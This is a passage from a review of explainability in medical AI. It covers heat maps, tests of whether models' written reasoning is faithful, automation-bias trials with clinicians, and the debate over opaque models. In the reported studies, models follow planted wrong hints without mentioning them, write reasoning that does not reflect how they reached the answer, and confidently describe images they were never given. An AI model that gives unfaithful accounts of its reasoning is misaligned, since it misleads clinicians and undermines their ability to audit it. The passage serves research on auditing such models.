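Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heat map is only a measurement. They use "explanation" to mean a description in words that predicts what the model will do with new images, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. "The model looked here" predicts very little, but anyone with access to the model can check a claim such as "immune cells in the tissue lower the score".

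They tried this on a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using small patches of a tissue slide. They used its developers' analyses to put together an explanation in which disorganised tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then moved the patch sideways in small steps to bring one of these features gradually into view, and tracked the score.

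The tests consistently supported the prediction about fat. But in one test the score rose as healthy glands came into view, and the researchers often found high scores for glands elsewhere. In another, the score rose as immune cells appeared, although many other areas with immune cells had low scores. These tests are quick and require no retraining, but they are not perfectly controlled. A patch has a fixed size, so when glands enter on one side, other tissue leaves on the other, and the loss of that tissue might explain the change in score.

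The researchers compared whole explanations by giving each one to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model of the time, along with GPT-4o's own description of a patch. GPT-4o then predicted whether the risk model's score for that patch was high or low. On 132 patches hand-picked from 15 slides, the detailed explanation predicted the scores with an AUROC of 0.62, while a nonsense explanation about cows and camels reached 0.55, close to guessing. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79. A much cruder explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did about as well, with 0.62 on all patches and 0.77 on the extreme ones. This small test therefore detected no benefit from the rest of the detailed explanation.

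## Is a model's written reasoning a record of how it reached a diagnosis?

Many newer diagnostic models generate written explanations of their diagnoses. These include language models, which work with text, and vision-language models, which also accept images. The explanations are easier to read than a heat map, but the same network generates them the same way it generates the diagnosis, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe the computation that produced the diagnosis.

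Both kinds of model work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision-language model turns the image into tokens too. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, uses 256 for each X-ray, one for every square of a 16 by 16 grid. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. If x is the image, q the question and r₁, r₂, … the tokens of the reasoning, the software picks them from these probabilities:

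next token of the reasoning: P(rₜ | x, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

answer: P(answer | x, q, r₁, …, r_T)

The model bases its diagnosis on all of its written reasoning, but also directly on the image and the question. The reasoning may have produced the diagnosis, or it may just accompany one the model would have given anyway.

Suppose the woman with the cough had gone to a hospital with a vision-language model, which wrote that there was a hazy opacity behind her heart, that this and the cough suggested pneumonia, and that the answer was yes. This explanation is plausible, meaning a doctor would find it convincing. It is faithful only if the opacity and the cough actually led the model to answer yes.

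A model's written reasoning is easy to mistake for a record of how it reached a diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models against those of an expert panel. The diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But a model that matched patterns and then wrote the textbook reasons for its diagnosis would also score well on both. To test whether the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

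### Misleading hints

An auditor could add a sentence to the woman's case stating that the correct answer is no. If the model then changes its answer to no, the added sentence caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models received hints containing a wrong answer to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while the other models' explanations almost never did. The researchers found these mentions by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

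Other models did better in *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,804 questions and seven kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or a highlighted option. When a hint changed the answer, GPT-4o's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 20% to 30% of the time, and that of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model trained to reason, did so up to 84% of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

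If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the auditor knows that the explanation is incomplete. An explanation that does mention the hint may still be wrong about everything else.

### Removing facts and editing the reasoning

If a patient's cough contributed to her diagnosis, deleting it from the case might change the model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the phrase in the question that each step of its reasoning was based on, then blanked out the phrases one at a time. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

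The other 90% may still have been relevant. If the opacity and the cough were each enough for a "yes", removing only one would not change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound for this reason. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, and accuracy fell slightly for all three. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field, adds that the experiment covered only multiple-choice questions.

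Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The researchers also reworded the questions without removing anything, which should not have changed any answers:

| | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after harmless rewording |
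|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposedly important fact. Many of the changes after a removal may therefore be due to general instability. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts that passed the test were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither appears in the printed summary of the case, so there may have been nothing to remove.

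A more direct test is to edit the reasoning. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, had two models write their reasoning about radiology images and then changed one clinical detail in it. In the woman's case, this could mean changing "opacity" to "no opacity". They put the edited text back as if the model had just written it, and let the model answer. LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma 4B's in 61.6%. When the researchers reworded the reasoning but kept the facts, only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma 4B's changed.

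This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect an answer, but the size of the effect depended on the method. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma. Edits that swapped left and right had less influence than edits about whether a finding was present, even when the text appeared as the model's own. The answer matched the swap in 17.2% of LLaVA-Med's 29 cases and 47.4% of MedGemma's 38, though both samples are small.

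LLaVA-Med's reasoning was also very short, averaging about 11 words, and sometimes nearly stated the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is that it appears enlarged, changing the reasoning is almost the same as changing the answer. The experiment also does not show how the model arrived at its original reasoning.

### Removing the image, or only the disease

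If an auditor sends the woman's question without her X-ray and the model still describes an opacity behind the heart, the description cannot have come from the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions without their images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal results. Its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

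Asadi and colleagues also found that four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks when they received no images. This understates how much the images mattered, because some guesses are correct by chance. On one medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without, so it kept 67% of its score. But random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept only 52% of its advantage over that. Some questions also include a written case history, from which a doctor could infer something without the image.

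In *OpenMedReason* (2026), giving five models blank images lowered their accuracy by roughly 25% and the scores for their reasoning by 30% to 51%. A grader with a checklist for each case could therefore detect much of the decline, but a reader who sees only the text may not. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model that outperformed both leading vision-language models and radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from those written for real images.

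A model can note that an image is missing and still give a diagnosis. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with white rectangles. The model pointed out the problem in 35 cases but gave a confident answer in 29 of them. When asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one, so asking didn't help to identify the unsupported answers.

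Removing the whole image is a crude test because it removes everything at once. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to erase only the lesion and fill the gap with realistic tissue. As a control, they edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image. Nine commercial models were correct on 83% to 89% of the original images, but still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images with the lesion erased.

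None of the nine models reported a finding on a blank image, so a model can pass the blank-image test and still fail the erasure test. The lesions had some influence, since the models answered "absent" or referred the case 27 to 47 percentage points more often after an erasure than after the control edit. Imperfect erasures explain only part of the failure. Specialists checked 36 erasures and accepted 20, and on those 20 the models still reported the erased lesion 43% of the time.

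Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. But on images from new sources, it found 47.6% of the real lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Rewording the question

The wording of a question can also affect a diagnosis. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this with 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini removed any that could change the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini's decision on 458 of 500 question-rewording pairs.

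On the American X-rays, the share of rewordings that changed a model's answer ranged from 3.3% for a specially trained version of MedGemma 4B to 36.8% for RadFM. The standard MedGemma 4B changed its answer after 6.7% of rewordings. On the 500 hardest questions, GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 19.3% of rewordings and Claude Haiku 4.5 after 22.8%.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. In one example, MedGemma 4B answered yes when asked whether the X-ray showed a pneumothorax, and no when asked whether there was evidence of a collapsed lung. Doctors also use "collapse" for atelectasis, which is a different condition.

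A model can also be consistent because it pays little attention to the image, so the researchers compared answers with the real image, a blank one and another patient's:

| | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that changed the answer | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Questions with at least one changed answer | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% |
| Different answer with another patient's image | 30.8% | 19.6% |

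Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that there is a tradeoff in which the larger model is more consistent but depends less on the image. The first two rows make this doubtful, because the larger model is more consistent by one count and less by the other. Its rate per question is also lower than its rate per rewording, which would be very unlikely if both counts used the same rewordings. The last two rows suggest that the larger model depends less on the image, but an answer that stays the same after a swap can be correct, for example if neither patient has the disease.

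The researchers then looked for the cause inside MedGemma 4B, using 158 cases in which a rewording had changed the answer. They applied a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary method described earlier, to layer 17 of the network's 34. One feature, number 3818, often changed greatly between the two versions of a question. Its strength was 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Can you see X?" "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68, so the feature does not simply detect the word "evidence". Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret the feature as responding to formal language and making the model more likely to answer no.

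To test whether the feature affected the answers, they subtracted its change from the hidden values h for the reworded question:

h_patched = h − (f_reworded − f_original) · d

Here f is the feature's strength and d is the direction in which it shifts the hidden values. On average, the procedure reversed 45% of the shift between yes and no, and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. It had almost no effect in 158 cases where the answer had stayed the same.

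Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the share of questions with a changed answer from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing another feature of similar strength had almost no effect. Putting every question into one standard form reduced the share of changed answers to 12.4% without access to the network's internals, and combining the two methods reduced it to 9.2%.

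The feature therefore causes some of the changes, though formality does not explain them all. In one published example, rewording the question more formally changed the answer from no to yes. The study did not examine written reasoning, but if formal wording had changed the woman's result to no, an explanation that discussed only her lungs would have left out the cause.

### When a model needs the written steps

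The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without it. *The AI Black Box* (Massachusetts General Hospital CLAI, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to write to solve a problem from reasoning that it writes because it has learned to do so.

MedGemma 4B has 34 layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next run, so the network can build on results it has already written down. Suppose a model has to calculate a drug dose from a patient's kidney function, which it must first estimate from age, weight and a blood test. If it gets the dose right only when it writes down the intermediate values, those values are part of the computation, and an auditor can check them to find the step that went wrong.

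Most of the experiments above do not refute the argument from necessity, because the models may not have needed the written steps. ChatGPT-5, for example, answered 92% of Afolabi and colleagues' questions correctly before they removed anything. An auditor can test whether a model needs the steps by having it answer with and without them. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about medical images and found that written reasoning often lowered accuracy. For such questions, the argument gives no reason to trust the text.

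There is some evidence that the steps matter more on harder problems. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed MiniMax's answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. But there were only 23 hard questions, and answers to hard questions may be less stable anyway.

Even on a hard problem, a model's written reasoning is a better record of the steps from the findings to the diagnosis than of where the findings came from. An auditor could check whether an opacity and a cough justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, but could not tell from the text whether the model wrote "opacity" because of the shadow on the patient's X-ray or because it tends to use that word in answers about pneumonia.

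The case for treating written reasoning as a record could also weaken as models change. A more capable network might solve in one pass a problem that once required written steps. MGH CLAI warns that future designs may carry intermediate results as hidden numbers instead of words, that developers may shorten the reasoning to save time, and that training may reward explanations for sounding logical. Some models already withhold their reasoning. Ji and colleagues excluded o4-mini-high from their faithfulness test because it often declined to provide its reasoning.

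Some problems would stay hidden even if every explanation looked sound. MGH CLAI gives the example of a model whose explanations are appropriate for each patient but whose recommendations vary with insurance status or postcode. An auditor could find this only by comparing recommendations across many patients.

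## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis?

An explanation that misdescribes a model's computation could still be useful if doctors made better decisions with it. They might accept more of the model's correct diagnoses or reject more of its wrong ones. Only the second effect protects patients from the model's errors, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

Suppose a model is right for a share q of patients. If explanations change the doctors' accuracy by R percentage points when the model is right and by W points when it is wrong, the overall change is

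change = q · R + (1 − q) · W

Explanations that simply make doctors more inclined to agree with the model might raise their accuracy by 4 points on cases the model gets right (R = +4) and lower it by 10 points on cases it gets wrong (W = −10). If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctors' overall accuracy rises by 2.6 points (3.6 − 1), even though they catch fewer of the model's errors. If it is right 70% of the time, their overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points (2.8 − 3).

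### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The doctor who sent home the woman with a pneumonia score of 0.11 may have made an error of omission. The program reported no finding, so a heat map that appears only with a reported finding could not have helped.

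*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. This is the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

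| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong unusually often, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

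### Heat maps from a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2023 that tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes for each patient.

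Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia detector. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which this model's heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

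Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Adding heat maps to the biased models improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, according to Healthcare Dive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points with the heat maps and by even more without them, so the trial shows only that the heat maps failed to undo most of the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) nevertheless cites the 9.1-point fall in an argument that transparency can be counterproductive.

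Jabbour's interpretation is that a clinician has to understand both the model's explanation and what it implies. Someone who sees coloured bones must know that the colour marks what influenced the score, and then conclude that the score is not evidence of pneumonia. In an earlier non-medical study of 200 people by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps of a defective classifier similarly made users only somewhat more doubtful.

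### Crediting the heat map with the model's contribution

Heat maps appeared to make radiologists more accurate in Nady, Salem and colleagues' *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster.

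The radiologists always saw the heat maps on the second reading, and the paper describes no interval between the two readings. Familiarity with the images could therefore explain some of the gain in speed and accuracy. The test set has 912 images from only 24 patients. If the radiologists read these images, they saw each patient 38 times on average, and remembering one patient could help with dozens of images.

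The study also did not have the radiologists read images with the model's answer but without a heat map. A map that highlights a tumour can reveal the model's answer, so the radiologists may have benefited from that answer rather than from an explanation of it. And the model misclassified only seven of the 912 test images, so the radiologists would have had very few chances to reject a wrong answer.

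A study of 35 neurosurgeons, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, shows why it matters to test a model's prediction without an explanation. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. If the study had not tested the prediction alone, the heat map would have appeared to add 6 points instead of 0.8. The study was one of only eight in the review (15.7%) judged to be at low risk of bias.

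Better evidence that explanations can raise accuracy comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma when they saw only a program's diagnosis and when they also saw an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked them on the image. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

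In this study too, the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second phase, on the same images as in the first. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite concern radiology. The dermatologists also agreed with the program slightly more often in the second phase, in 87% of the readings analysed for eye movements, up from 86%. When a program is usually right, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy even if nobody gets better at spotting its errors. When the program was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases.

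Other positive results have similar limits. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* included wrong predictions in a test on genetic syndromes. Participants' confidence fell more after a wrong prediction when they also saw an explanation, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm the difference.

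### Written explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps in 85 doctors and medical students. All had training in chest X-rays, but most were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images: 20 with the program's suggested finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

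Over all the images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because two opposite effects cancelled out. When the program's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, they did better with text, because they tended to agree with the program anyway.

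The program first predicted a finding and then wrote an explanation to fit it, even when the finding was wrong. This may be partly why participants accepted wrong suggestions. The most misleading explanations contained mostly true statements about the X-ray. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they had no explanation. They still liked the text best, and thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the suggestions for both.

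When good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with combined text and heat maps than with no explanation. But a hospital cannot choose to show only the helpful explanations, because it would already have to know which suggestions were wrong.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a larger benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in their answers. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

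The last two columns below show how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's first choice. Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Match when the model was right | Match when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
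| Ranked list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with a ranked list of diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They accepted correct diagnoses more often, so the reasoning seems to have persuaded them more than it alerted them to errors.

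Even this comparison is uncertain. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, and radiologists who gave the same wrong answer might have made that mistake unaided. The advice was also right slightly more often with step-by-step reasoning (16 of 20 cases) than with a single diagnosis (15 of 20), and that one extra case can account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the groups. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they compared only cases in which the three forms of advice were all right or all wrong.

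### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when they are sorted by how often the model was wrong. Explanations look best in studies where the advice was always or nearly always right, because any increase in clinicians' agreement with the model then counts as an improvement. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed four commonly studied factors and found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' existing views of AI had more consistent effects than explanations or clinicians' expertise.

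Experience protected some of the mammogram readers against wrong advice, but Chanda and colleagues found no correlation between dermatologists' experience and how much the explanations helped them. A reader's ability to verify the advice may matter more than experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to check.

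An error also has to be visible in the explanation. Kayser and colleagues found that a poor heat map could help participants reject a wrong suggestion, whereas the coloured bones in the Jabbour trial did little to help clinicians, possibly because Kayser's participants had to rate after each case how useful the explanation had been for judging whether the AI was right. The researchers asked this partly to make people engage with the explanations, and a hospital's software might not include such a question.

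Examining an explanation takes time. Kayser's participants needed 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a heat map, which would add about 12 minutes to a list of 100 patients. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that under time pressure, an explanation can fix a reader's attention on the model's interpretation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites one study both as evidence that explanations helped clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and as one of several that found over-reliance linked to reassuring explanations or time pressure. These findings can both be true, for different readers or cases.

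### What a clinician's review can catch

Clinicians do catch errors. When the step-by-step advice was wrong, Spitzer's radiologists gave a different diagnosis about 70% of the time. But they also departed from correct advice 6% to 9% of the time, which matters more as models improve. If the 70% and 9% rates held for a model that is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, the radiologists would overrule about 86 correct diagnoses and 35 wrong ones. Even if they corrected all 35, the 86 new errors and the 15 they missed would total 101, compared with 50 before the review.

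The rates would probably change with a better model, and doctors treating real patients can examine them and order more tests. Still, Spitzer and colleagues report that the language model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

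Review is more useful when the doctor and the model make mistakes on different patients. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found this for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model was more accurate on easier X-rays, and physicians were more accurate on harder ones. The best results came from having the model read the X-rays first and pass the ones it was uncertain about to a physician. This arrangement would not catch errors that a biased model made with confidence.

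Doctors can also keep their judgment more independent by reaching a diagnosis before they see the model's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce over-reliance. Diagnosing first also gives some protection against errors of omission, because the doctor has searched the image before learning that the model found nothing. However, the doctor has to read every image in full, which takes up much of the time the model might save.

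No form of review helps much when the doctor has nothing to check the output against. A radiologist can look for the shadow behind the woman's heart, but cannot see whatever allowed Gichoya and colleagues' networks to recognise race. A doctor who sees one patient at a time also cannot tell that a model misses pneumonia more often in one group than in another.

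## Should an accurate but opaque model be used at all?

Neither explanations nor review by doctors reliably reveals an opaque model's errors, so a hospital needs another justification for using one. Some philosophers and physicians think good test results are enough. Others think a hospital should insist on a model people can understand, even if that model is somewhat less accurate.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

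In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London published an influential defence of opaque models. His argument, which Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sets out and criticises, runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use treatments that nobody fully understands, provided that trials have shown that they work.
2. An opaque model is in the same position, because researchers can test its results without understanding how it produces them.
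3. Hospitals should therefore judge a model by its tested results and not reject it for being opaque.

Good historical evidence supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from breast cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London adds that a less accurate model also harms people, because it misses disease or sends healthy people for needless tests.

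The second premise is weaker. A tablet contains the same dose wherever a patient takes it. A model's weights also stay the same after a trial, but hospitals may feed it different images, and nobody knows which properties of those images its score depends on. Grote argues that a drug trial usually predicts the drug's effects in ordinary practice if it included similar patients, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. He cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many photographs taken in poor light at a hospital in Thailand.

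That example has little to do with opacity. An interpretable model would also have failed to grade the dark photographs, and the staff could see that the program had not graded them. Opacity is more dangerous when the program keeps producing ordinary-looking scores, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did at an unfamiliar hospital. Nobody could have listed in advance which changes in the images would require a new test.

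London accepts that models need this kind of testing. He would restrict each model to the task it was tested on, try it on data from varied settings, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. But it can be hard to know which uses to rule out. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described several models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, the most accurate of which was a neural network. A readable set of rules learned from the same data included one that said asthma lowers the risk of death, and the network had presumably learned the same pattern. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network's predictions to decide who could safely go home, some of those patients might have died.

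London answers that the forecast was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that using it for another purpose would be the mistake. This is true, but someone has to notice the pattern before anyone can warn against that use, and in this case the readable model revealed it.

### Trust without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to specify what makes an opaque model trustworthy. They begin with a problem for explanations. If a second program is supposed to show how the model works, the user needs a reason to believe the second program, and a third program that explained the second would need the same support. They therefore look for evidence outside the model. In their view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, and four things indicate reliability:

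- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results reflect core features of the problem and are not artefacts of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma call this position computational reliabilism. They do not think a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first.

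The main difficulty is that a model can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A good overall record can also hide poor performance on a particular group of patients. A doctor who trusted the pneumothorax model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited because of its overall record would have been least justified in doing so for untreated patients.

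Grote objects that the formal definition of reliability is too weak, because it requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give a trustworthy result than an unreliable one. A model that is right for 60% of patients could then count as reliable if its predecessor was right for 55%. Durán and Jongsma are also unclear about transparency. They say computational reliabilism does not require it, but later write that "transparency by itself is necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

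### Explanations as false reassurance

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in 2021 against a compromise in which regulators allow opaque models only if each result comes with an explanation. They point out that the explanation usually comes from a second, simpler program fitted to the model's outputs. This program cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation may therefore not reflect how the model reached its result, and a doctor who accepts it gains only what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Two nearly identical images can also receive very different explanations.

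*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients and recommends rigorous testing on the developer's own data and elsewhere. Babic and colleagues want more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

The evidence on heat maps and on clinicians' decisions largely supports these warnings. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds that explanations are unstable, only loosely faithful to the model and poorly validated in clinics.

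However, the warnings are about requiring explanations for approval or using them to guide one patient's care. An auditor can use an unreliable explanation as a lead and test it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) reviews the main criticisms and finds none of them a decisive reason to stop developing better explanation methods.

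Some methods test the model directly rather than relying on a second program that imitates it. For example, an auditor can paint out a scanner mark, run the model again, and see how the score changes. Babic and colleagues suggest that users should also be able to request outputs for altered inputs.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations of opaque models mislead people, but thinks people should stop using such models. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor cannot tell which one. An explanation that was always right would itself be a readable model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes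 decision if an equally accurate readable one exists.

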